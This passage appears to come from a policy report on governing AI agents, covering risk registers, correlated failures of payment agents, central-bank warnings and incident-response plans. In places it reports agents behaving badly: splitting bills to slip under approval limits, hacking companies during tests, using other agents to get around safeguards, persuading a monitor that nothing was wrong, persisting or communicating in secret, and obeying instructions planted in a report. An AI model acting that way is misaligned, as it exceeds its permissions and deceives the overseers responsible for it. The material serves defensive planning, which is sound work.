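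The person who accepts a risk should be accountable for the loss and have the authority to stop the agent. In the invoice company, that is the finance director. The head of accounts payable owns the entry and must make sure that employees actually phone suppliers. Separating the roles prevents an owner from accepting more risk instead of fixing a neglected safeguard. If a failure could close the company, the board should decide whether to accept the risk.

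Whoever accepts a risk should also record what the decision depends on. The finance director accepted one fraud every ten years because the phone call was supposed to expose nine in ten attempts. If a test shows that it exposes only half, the company should expect a fraud every two years, and the director needs to decide again. If nobody with enough authority will accept the risk, the company has to add safeguards, take away the permission that creates the risk or stop using the agent.

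### What reopens an entry

A review date catches slow changes, but some events should reopen an entry immediately:

- The company changes the agent's model, even to one that is better overall.
- The agent gets a new tool or permission.
- A safeguard fails a test, or staff start making exceptions to it.
- The company has an incident or near miss, or learns of one elsewhere involving the same model.
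- The agent's workload grows. If the number of bills doubles, so does the expected number of frauds.

If the near miss was a split bill, the company should check whether the agent has split others, and raise the likelihood score if it has. It should also check whether the agent could get around any other limit in the same way.

GovTech wants governance teams to update their registers when threats or regulations change, with the changes carrying over to "all future assessments". That could leave out agents already running. Each entry should therefore name the model, tools and databases it depends on, so that when the supplier database changes, the team can find every entry that relies on it. A minor model update need not stop the agent for a week, but somebody should rerun the relevant tests before the agent makes more payments.

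### The White House accord

The largest AI companies have now promised to check their own safeguards in a similar way. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

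1. Internal controls monitor the models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the companies should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
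4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

A smaller company can copy this arrangement. At the invoice company, the phone call to the supplier is an internal control. Someone outside the accounts department could test it by submitting a false change of bank details every few months. An outside auditor could compare the phone log with the list of new accounts, and the board could ask to hear about every failed test.

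Extra layers help most when they do not all depend on the same information. An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to share may miss what the company missed. Audits are also too slow to stop an incident in progress. An auditor might have noticed months earlier that OpenAI's rules for stopping tests were weak, but could not have intervened when staff let a test continue on 27 June.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a signatory that never appointed an auditor would break its promise but no rule created by the accord. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*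 (The Straits Times, 2026), Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not name any members. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open whether its measures will become law.

### Should a register include only proven risks?

Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This helps keep the register short, which matters because frightening scenarios are easy to invent and the accounts department could not use a list of 1,600. A real case also helps an assessor judge likelihood, and the risk's owner can cite it to colleagues who think the risk is far-fetched.

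But the rule works badly for new technology, because a register that requires past cases can help later developers but can't protect the first victims of a new kind of failure. Before 2026, a developer would probably have struggled to find a case of an agent attacking a real company because the company shared its name with a fictional one. By the time Anthropic found such an attack and developers could cite it, the victim had already lost data. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini later turned out to have hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests.

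OpenAI's message board shows another gap. GovTech's draft register includes the risk that an agent will use other agents to get around safeguards, but lists it under the capability to delegate tasks. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so an assessor who listed their intended capabilities would probably have left out delegation, and therefore this risk. Better evidence alone would not have fixed that omission, because the evidence rule would not have caused it.

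GovTech's own guidance offers a partial solution. It tells developers to ask what the worst outcome would be if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. It also allows a register to include new risks with no known effective safeguard. A company could therefore keep a short second list of unprecedented risks that could cause severe harm through access the agent already has. Each risk would have an owner and a deadline for investigating or removing it.

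The company can often produce the evidence itself. To find out whether the invoice agent splits bills, it could set up a copy of the agent with no access to real money, give the copy a bill for 12,000 euros and refuse approval. If the copy prepares three smaller payments, the company has its first documented case of the risk. If it doesn't, the company should still keep the limit on total payments per supplier, because a few clean runs are weak evidence that the agent never splits bills.

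### Harms the hazard table leaves out

GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* gives the example of a customer-service agent that refunds every complaint to raise its resolution rate. The obvious harm is lost money, but none of the nine hazard categories clearly covers money lost by mistake (fraud comes under illegal activities). This is odd, because GovTech's impact scale measures losses in dollars and its draft register mentions financial loss from unauthorised transactions. GovTech says its list of categories is not complete, and a company can easily add one, as the entry above does.

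The table also has no categories for disrupted markets, lost jobs or conflict between states. Adding these would be harder, because one company's agent may contribute very little to any of them. If thousands of companies use the same model to manage payments and it wrongly withholds money from suppliers on the same day, each company might record a minor delay while some suppliers run out of cash. Khan and colleagues have a category for systemic risk, but their example involves only the two agents handling a prescription.

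In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. As agents deal with more outsiders, failures can arise that no single organisation's safeguards can address.

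The invoice company would face this if its suppliers began using agents to send bills and negotiate payment dates. The head of accounts payable could stop the company's own agent, but not the suppliers' agents. For each risk they examine, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, and they describe the gap where nobody can. A company could add a field to its register that records who can act on each risk. For some risks this would be a bank, an industry body or a regulator, and the company would have to ask them for a safeguard it cannot provide itself.

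## How can risks to society and the economy be assessed and recorded?

A company's risk register lists the ways its agents could harm the company, so a harm spread over thousands of companies may be too small at each one to appear in any register. Agents can cause this kind of harm by failing at the same time, by reacting to each other, or by slowly changing the economy while working as intended.

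### Many agents with one weakness

Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. The expected number of failures is 10 a year whether or not the failures share causes, but shared causes change how they are spread over time.

| | Separate causes | One-tenth of the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A typical year | 4 to 16 failures | 4 to 15 failures | No failures |
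| Chance that all 1,000 fail in one year | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

In the middle column, each firm's agent has a 0.1% chance of failing because of a model that all the firms use, and the rest of its risk comes from causes of its own. The results look almost the same as those in the first column until the year when all the agents fail. Each firm would enter the same 1% in its register in all three cases, so adding up the registers would not reveal the difference.

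Whether firms' agents fail separately or together matters because the damage grows faster than the number of failures. Ten firms with broken payment agents can hire help, make payments manually or ask their suppliers to wait. If the country has enough engineers to repair 50 firms' systems at a time, separate failures will practically never exceed that number, but a shared failure affecting 1,000 firms would leave 950 waiting for repairs.

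If the failures of any two firms have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share of firms that fail is σ²[(1 − ρ)/*N* + ρ], where *N* is the number of firms and σ² is the variance for a single firm. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second term, ρσ², stays the same. In the middle column, ρ is about 0.1, which raises the standard deviation from about 3 failures a year to about 32.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) propose a theory of the financial risk from AI agents. They work for the Federal Reserve but do not write on its behalf. They measure the risk from a single agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm reaches. They prove that when many agents run on the same model, part of the risk remains however many agents there are. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this part and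 that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance.

The numbers are illustrative, and the case against monitoring depends partly on an assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action. This is true of some actions, such as cryptocurrency transfers. But a bank that holds large payments for an hour gives a reviewer time to stop them, so regulators can also reduce the risk by making fewer actions irreversible.

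Having firms use models from different developers should work well against an outage or a faulty update, which usually affects one developer's customers. It may work less well against shared errors of judgement. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their decisions were after removing the part that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its value. More capable models were more similar by this measure, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging over even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance in a single model's decisions.

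The evidence is weaker than it looks because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. It also concerns trading decisions rather than breakdowns. Still, a regulator shouldn't assume that opinions from three developers are independent.

### Agents that react to one another

Agents can also cause trouble when none of them is faulty. Suppose purchasing agents at hundreds of shops detect that a product is running low, and each orders double as a precaution. The supplier runs out, and the agents detect a worse shortage and order more. Human buyers do this too, but agents can place several rounds of orders before anyone at the supplier has read the first.

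In markets, a fall in prices can lead agents to sell, which lowers prices further. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) examines a case in which ordinary savers take advice from agents that share a model, and all sell at once. Financial regulators usually worry about large investors acting alike when they trade with borrowed money, but here the sellers would be many small customers whose individual decisions look harmless.

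Ross and colleagues tested how shared behaviour affects a simulated market with one asset, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, and most closely when all the traders were AI. Agents that act alike can therefore steady a market if they judge the asset's value correctly.

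The researchers then gave every agent false commentary in every round, claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

The test was severe because all the AI traders in a market used the same model and unanimous commentary told them to trade on the lower value. Real traders would see conflicting reports and use different models, so the figures do not predict the size of a real crash. The experiment does support the Berkeley center's proposal to test agents together, because the agents' tendency to agree helped in one market and did damage in the other.

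### What central banks concluded

The Bank of England has published the most on this subject. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, set out four concerns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025): the use of AI by banks and insurers, its use in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks.

A year later, the committee found little evidence that financial firms used advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), firms rarely used it for core decisions such as lending or trading, partly because they considered it too unpredictable. But the committee expected the risks to grow, possibly quickly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and markets. It reasoned that a firm deciding whether to use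 an agent may ignore harm to others, such as more payment fraud or sharper market swings.

In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank, Breeden (2026) warned that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. She raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely, and cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 as a case in which a security product caused the disruption.

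Central banks have begun their own experiments to learn which designs lead agents to follow each other. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, consulted in June on good practices for firms using AI. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it said in October that firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. This fits Breeden's view that a person is unlikely to be able to check every action. However, if many firms choose similar triggers, such as a 5% fall in prices, their agents will all stop and wait for approval at once, and anyone who needs to sell may find no buyers.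 A regulator would have to compare firms' triggers to notice this risk.

The warnings became more specific in November. In *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Jakubowski (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, thinks trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the whole committee then warned about agents at different institutions responding to similar information. No agent-driven financial crisis has occurred, so these warnings rest on reasoning, simulations and experience with earlier technology.

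### Where people use agents

To judge how close such a crisis might be, officials need to know what agents are doing. Surveys often don't distinguish agents from chatbots, so the UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, studied the tools that developers publish for agents. Most of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent one or more tools, such as access to a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet.

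In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The share of downloads for tools that take actions, rather than read or analyse information, rose from 27% to 65%.

Most tools that take actions support work with moderate consequences, but high-stakes financial occupations have more of these tools than the overall pattern would suggest. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. According to *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a payment may be impossible to reverse.

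A download in the study does not prove that anyone used the tool, and the researchers could not see private tools inside companies. The figures are also compatible with the Bank's finding that financial firms are cautious, because anyone can publish a payment tool. For correlated failure, the biggest gap is that a list of tools does not show which model each agent runs on. A regulator could see the number of payment tools grow without knowing whether one bad model update would affect 2% or 80% of the agents using them.

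Some agent services are already large enough for their risks to society to matter. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) note that Muse, an agent system Meta released in September, quickly reached over four million users. They argue that regulators should judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, because the computing power used to train its model reveals little about these factors.

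Stein thinks the dangers of large-scale use, such as many agents withdrawing money from banks at once, are mostly theoretical so far. He proposes tracking the tools available to agents as an early signal. His data can provide one, since an unofficial calendar tool appeared on a developer site months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own.

### Changes that never become incidents

Suppose the invoice agent works perfectly for five years. The company stops hiring junior accountants, the remaining staff forget how to run payments by hand, and the agent's supplier becomes the only one that fits the company's systems. Nobody has breached a limit, so there is no control incident to report. But if thousands of companies do the same, young accountants have fewer ways into the profession. This slow change can also make a correlated failure worse, because fewer people could keep payments going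 during an outage.

The evidence on jobs is mixed and concerns AI in general rather than agents. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

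These results conflict less than they seem to, because employers can take on fewer beginners without cutting their total staff, at least for a few years. The Canadian result suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the fall in youth hiring. A government could not tell from any of the three findings how many jobs agents have replaced.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, also describes effects on employment and education as accumulating gradually. It recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for such effects, and quick containment for harms that spread fast. In practice, a government would track a few statistics every year, such as the number of trainee accountants, and decide in advance what change would make it act.

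### What the existing lists cover

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tells developers of the most advanced models how they can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harms that arise from the most capable models and can spread through the products built on them. The code names four such risks that every developer who signs its safety chapter must assess:

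- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

A wave of failed payments fits none of these. The code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to economic security and critical infrastructure. But a developer knows its model much better than it knows the economy. It may not know, for example, that half of a country's building firms pay their suppliers through software that runs on the model.

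*AGENTSAFE* takes its categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which is much broader. The repository's researchers collected risks from published frameworks and sorted them into seven domains. They also classified each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. One domain covers socioeconomic and environmental harm, including inequality, worse jobs and concentrated power. A category in another domain covers risks from interactions between agents. Officials can use the repository to check for risks they have missed. It doesn't rank risks by likelihood or impact, and the number of documents that mention a risk is a poor measure of either because authors copy from each other.

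National risk registers do rank risks. Officials choose a reasonable worst case for each one, which is the worst version that is still plausible enough to plan for. In the UK's National Risk Register, they then score it from 1 to 5 for impact, considering matters such as deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. They also score its likelihood from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural hazards, the score depends on the chance of the scenario happening within five years:

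| Likelihood score | Chance within five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Each risk has a lead government department. The UK analyses slow changes separately, as "chronic" risks, and in 2025 it included AI among them. Separate analysis suits a risk such as the gradual loss of skills, which has no start date and no obvious worst case. But somebody has to connect this analysis to the assessment of sudden risks, because a gradual loss of skills raises the impact of a sudden failure.

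### A national entry for payment agents

The UK register already includes technical failures at a major retail bank and in critical financial infrastructure. A failure of payment agents would be different, because the banks could all be working normally while their customers' agents sent them no instructions. The entry below uses the UK scales, but the country and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
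|---|---|
| Reasonable worst case | On the last working day of the month, an updated model wrongly treats ordinary payments as fraud. Agents at 40,000 firms hold back wages and supplier payments for three days. |
| Size | At 50,000 euros per firm per day, 6 billion euros arrive late. At ten employees per firm, 400,000 people wait for their wages. |
| Likelihood | 3 out of 5. A 1% chance each year is a 4.9% chance over five years. Confidence is low. |
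| Impact | 3 out of 5. Some small suppliers fail and some households miss rent payments, but most of the money arrives eventually. |
| Safeguards | (1) Software suppliers give a new model to 2% of payment agents first, and keep it there past the end of a month. (2) Firms keep a way to pay wages without an agent and test it twice a year. (3) Banks agree in advance to extend short-term credit to affected customers. |
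| Slow indicators | Agents start more than 10% of business payments, and over half of those agents use one family of models. More than one firm in five fails the wage test. |
| Fast indicators | Three unconnected firms report the same fault within a week. By noon, the value of business payments is 30% below normal for that date. |
| Owner | Finance ministry. The central bank watches the indicators and reports to it. |
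| What happens at a threshold | After a slow indicator, the ministry has three months to reassess the risk and propose new safeguards. After a fast one, the central bank calls the software suppliers and major banks the same day. |
| Review | Every year, or after any failure that affects more than 100 firms |

The gradual release is probably the most useful safeguard. If it works, the fault reaches 800 firms instead of 40,000. The release has to run past the end of a month because a model might process small daily bills correctly but flag a large batch of wages as fraud. The wage test would also help with many other problems, such as a cyberattack or a supplier going bankrupt.

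If the annual chance were 1.1% instead of 1%, the five-year chance would be about 5.4% and the likelihood score would rise to 4, but nobody can currently distinguish a 1% annual chance from a 1.1% one. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, wrote in the programme for NIST's May workshop that isolated incidents offer little insight into how likely they are to recur. Better data will take time. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

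### Who could own such a risk

The model's developer can delay or withdraw an update but may not know who depends on the model. Each firm knows what its own agent does but nothing about the other 39,999 agents. A central bank can see payments slowing across the economy but may have no authority over the software company whose agents stopped sending them. A technology ministry may understand the model but have no relationship with the banks.

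The finance ministry is a reasonable choice because it can bring these organisations together, propose laws and spend public money. Leaving ownership to the industry would be a mistake because, as the Bank of England's committee said, firms weigh their own costs and may neglect everyone else's. Similarly, in Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage its failure would do to others.

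Giving a ministry responsibility for a risk does not guarantee that it will act. The UK Treasury can place technology suppliers that are critical to finance under the regulators' supervision. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (April 2026) reported that Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, had complained that these powers were "sitting unused". A minister replied that the government expected to make its first decisions that year on which suppliers to include. A register entry should therefore state what the owner must do and by when, so that Parliament can check whether the owner has done it.

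Some of the owner's tools will also need changing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the tools for protecting the whole financial system focus on human failure. For example, a regulator can calm a panic among bank customers by announcing that their deposits are safe. Whether an agent would respond to that announcement depends on what it reads and how its developer trained it.

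It is harder to assign an owner to risks that develop slowly. A labour ministry could monitor youth employment, but schools, employers and tax policy all affect it. The ministry might first need to add a question about agents to the national survey of employers, because at present it could not distinguish the effects of agents from those of other AI.

### Are these entries too vague to act on?

A critic could object that a risk register entry such as "agents may destabilise the economy" gives nobody anything to act on. On this view, the probability is a guess, the scenario is invented, and an official can point to the entry as proof that the government has dealt with the problem. There is a precedent in Britain, whose risk register had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks for years before Covid-19. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic,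 and criticised its reliance on a single worst-case scenario.

The criticism applies to many entries. A government that plans only for the month-end fault above might be unprepared for agents that pay too much, pay twice or pay a criminal. It should write several different scenarios and favour safeguards that help in most of them. Being able to pay wages without an agent helps whenever agents stop, but not when money has already gone to the wrong account, so the plan also needs a way to hold or recall payments in bulk.

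Recording a risk can be useful even when its probability is a guess, provided that the entry leads to a measurement or a decision. A government can ask software suppliers which models their payment agents use without knowing the exact chance of a payment failure. If 70% use the same model, the finance ministry has a specific problem to work on. If no supplier will answer, the ministry has learned that it needs the power to require an answer.

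## What should an organisation's emergency plan for agents contain?

Safeguards sometimes fail, so an organisation also needs an emergency plan for the hours after an agent does something it shouldn't. Many organisations have rehearsed a plan for cyberattacks, but Hengesbaugh (2026) observes in *Thought for the week* that few have updated theirs for AI. Those older plans are usually written for an outside intruder, whereas a misbehaving agent is already inside with valid credentials and may look for a way around whatever the responders block.

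### The ten practices

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover the whole response. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they emphasise unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. A company that only uses agents, such as the invoice company, can still adapt nearly all the practices.

| Stage | Practice | At the invoice company |
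|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Keep the agent's bank credentials where staff can revoke them in one step |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Name the people who may stop the agent, and rehearse |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Compare the bank's list of payments with the approved bills |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Plant a false payment and see whether anyone reacts |
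| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copy logs and the agent's memory to storage it cannot reach |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Revoke bank access, then halt the agent |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Try to repeat the failure against the new safeguard |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Phone the bank and the supplier |
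| Report | 9. Notify government | Contact the authorities on a list drawn up beforehand, with any legal deadlines |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish what other users of the same model need to know |

### Two guides for companies that use agents

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is written for executives and security teams at organisations that run AI in their daily business, and for small firms where one person looks after all the computers. Its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) is a concept that extends NIST's older guidance. The institute assumes that incidents are inevitable and judges readiness by observability (how well staff can see what an AI system is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely they can contain it).

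Staff who can stop a system but can't see which part has failed tend to stop too much. As its main addition, the institute therefore proposes halting the smallest part that will contain the problem, such as one tool or one outside connection. In its example, an agent plans a manufacturer's production and ships its goods. The agent reads a report containing planted instructions and sends out an unauthorised shipment at night. Without good records, the developer insists that the model is normal, the software provider blames an unexpected command, and the manufacturer goes back to doing the work by hand. In the better version of the example, software blocks the shipping order and leaves the agent's other work running.

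That better version relies on a second AI system to analyse the logs, and the institute wants such systems to infer causes and improve their own defences. This is risky because the two systems may share a weakness. A company would be safer letting AI suggest causes while fixed rules decide what to block.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, writes mainly for people who defend AI systems. Its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) has reading paths for security leaders, engineers, incident responders, compliance staff and project leads. Unlike the Japanese guide, it includes named roles and playbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for particular incidents. For example, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal staff advise.

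However, all six of CoSAI's sample playbooks cover attacks, such as poisoned training data or instructions planted in an agent's memory. A company that adopted them unchanged would have no playbook for an agent that exceeds its limits without being attacked. The invoice company could take its roles from CoSAI and the idea of narrow containment from Japan, then write the missing playbook itself.

### Preparation

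CoSAI recommends an inventory of every model in use, with its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. For agents, the inventory should also list every credential, what it gives access to, who can revoke it and how long that takes. It should name the model behind each agent, so that staff can find other agents that may share a fault. Japan's institute favours a machine-readable parts list covering models, datasets and their suppliers, but warns that the list can't show what a system does while it runs.

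Revoking credentials is usually the best way to halt an agent because it also stops copies that nobody knows about. But it may not work immediately. If the bank issues access tokens that last an hour, the invoice agent could keep paying for up to an hour after someone changes its password, making about 50 more payments at its normal speed. Staff will discover this delay only if they test the halt. They also need controls outside the agent's reach, which the Japanese institute describes as an isolated interface with higher privileges than the system it controls.

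The agencies recommend a written control policy that matches defined scenarios with responses, and software that carries out some of those responses automatically. At the invoice company, the software might close the connection to the bank at the 101st payment in an hour. For everything else, the plan must set out who can act. FBI's *COUNTERSHIFT 01*, written for organisations under attack, recommends deciding in advance which protections act automatically, who may act without waiting and which decisions stay with the person in charge of the service. The rule in the invoice company's register, which suits most agents, is that anyone who sees a warning sign may stop the agent but only the finance director may restart it.

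Outside help also takes time to arrange. The agencies recommend working with independent auditors, and critics quoted in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) think that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established incident-response firms. An incident-response firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network, while METR's staff have more experience of reading what agents write. An AI developer probably needs both kinds of help, and the invoice company needs contact details for an incident-response firm.

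### Detection

A malfunctioning agent may persuade a monitor that nothing is wrong, as Mythos 5 did with Anthropic's monitor. Monitors should compare an agent's actions with records it cannot change. For example, an ordinary program could check the bank's own list of payments against the bills and approvals in the accounts every ten minutes, which would catch a split bill however the agent justified it.

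The invoice company makes about 400 payments a day, so a simple program can check all of them and a person can check a few. AI companies have a harder problem because their tests produce far more data than people can read. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in tests. The October guidance advises against relying on AI alone. It also recommends that security teams consider the software around the model, the machine it runs on and the network, since each layer can expose activity that the others miss.

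Monitors also fail, often without anyone noticing. Somebody outside the accounts department should occasionally plant a payment that breaks a rule and time how long it takes a person to respond. The monitor should also send a regular signal, so that a missed signal triggers an alert.

Outsiders may notice a problem first. The agencies advise organisations to create a channel for third parties to report problems. For the invoice company, this mostly means making sure that whoever answers the phone knows what to do when a supplier mentions a strange payment.

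### Severity levels

The agencies tell organisations to score the severity of incidents and near misses but have not yet published a common scale. Microsoft's incident workflow for agents specifies a response for each severity level. At the most serious level, staff activate a kill switch, isolate the agent from the network, preserve its logs and tell the incident commander and legal staff within an hour. At the next level, they disable the affected tool or rule, switch the agent to read-only mode if it has one and review the past 24 hours of logs. Less serious incidents go into the normal repair queue.

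A scale also needs to include events that have done no harm yet, because a team that waited for effects on outsiders would react late. NSA (2026) describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts", but the definition it wrote with the other agencies doesn't require any effect on outsiders.

The scale below starts from impact, which is the harm so far plus the harm likely in the next hour if nobody acts. The responder adds one level if the harm cannot be undone, and another if the incident involves several agents or has reached systems outside the agent's task. If nobody knows whether one of these conditions applies, the responder assumes it does. The maximum is level 4.

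| Level | Starting impact | First response | Who approves a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss, and nobody outside the team affected | Block the task and let the agent do other work | The agent's owner |
| 2 | A loss or delay that one department can absorb | Within 15 minutes, remove the agent's ability to change anything | The owner, after a colleague checks the repair |
| 3 | A serious loss to the company, or harm to an outsider | Immediately halt the agent and any others that may share the fault | The finance director |
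| 4 | Danger to life or to the company's survival | Immediately halt every agent that could be involved and cut their network access | The chief executive, after an outside review |

Paying an honest supplier twice is level 2. Sending 20,000 euros to a fraudster starts at level 2 but rises to level 3 because the money is probably gone. Several small losses with the same cause should count as one incident. Otherwise, a fault that costs 300 euros a time could drain the account while each loss stayed at level 2. The boundaries between levels are matters of judgement, but a responder who is unsure will choose the higher level and can lower it once the facts are known.

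### When halting does harm

The plan should compare the cost of halting an agent with the cost of letting it run. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of halting and *L* the loss that halting would prevent, then halting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Suppose an hour's halt costs the invoice company 200 euros in staff time, and an hour with a faulty agent would cost 20,000 euros. Staff should then halt the agent if the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the same agent also pays wages, and a halt on payday would cost 5,000 euros, the threshold rises to 25%. A tested way to pay wages by hand would reduce the cost of halting and so lower the threshold.

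Halting can also leave a job half done. The invoice agent first tells the bank to pay and then marks the bill as paid. If someone stops it between those steps, the money leaves but the bill still looks unpaid, and whoever takes over may pay it again. A unique reference for each bill largely solves this, if the payment software rejects a second payment with the same reference. Other jobs are harder to interrupt. An agent might have moved half the customer records to a new database, or control the refrigeration in a vaccine store.

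A safe fallback completes or reverses the current step without relying on the agent. In the vaccine store, it could be an ordinary thermostat set to a fixed temperature. For payments, the software that sends them could finish the one in progress, unless that payment is the suspicious one, and refuse any more. The agent can then go into read-only mode, where it prepares payments for a person to send. But read-only mode is unsuitable if the agent might be leaking data, because reading the data makes the leak possible.

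### Evidence

Shutting an agent down may destroy evidence, because its memory and recent reasoning sometimes exist only in the running program. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which an organisation deletes after each task so that an agent cannot leave anything behind for later runs. This makes losing evidence more likely, because the record of an incident is deleted with the infrastructure unless logs are sent to separate storage as the agent works.

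Staff should revoke the agent's credentials first, because that stops most of the harm and destroys no evidence. Then they can pause the machine, copy its memory and disk, and shut it down. Microsoft's workflow lists activating the kill switch before preserving logs, which is safe only if the logs are already stored elsewhere.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that structured information, such as users' prompts, can help explain why an agent caused harm, and that existing reporting processes don't provide enough of it. At the invoice company, the file should contain the list of payments, the agent's instructions, the bills and emails it read, each tool it used, its permissions at the time and the exact version of the model. Microsoft also keeps the record of which rules allowed or blocked each action, for the length of the investigation plus three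 years. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for these records because, as Japan's institute points out, an AI system's abnormal behaviour is often hard to reproduce.

### Recovery

Testing a safeguard directly is more convincing evidence that containment holds than watching the agent behave well for a while, since even 30 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. Suppose the company has set a limit of 5,000 euros a day on unapproved payments to any one supplier. An employee can submit three payments of 4,000 euros without using the agent. If the payment software rejects the second and third, the limit will hold against an agent that tries the same thing. Somebody should then look for other ways around the limit, such as two supplier records for the same company.

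Staff also need to look for anything the agent left behind, including notes in shared files, scheduled tasks, new accounts and saved passwords. Wiping the agent's memory is not enough if the next copy can read a note in the accounts database. The agencies recommend searching test environments for ways agents could persist or communicate in secret.

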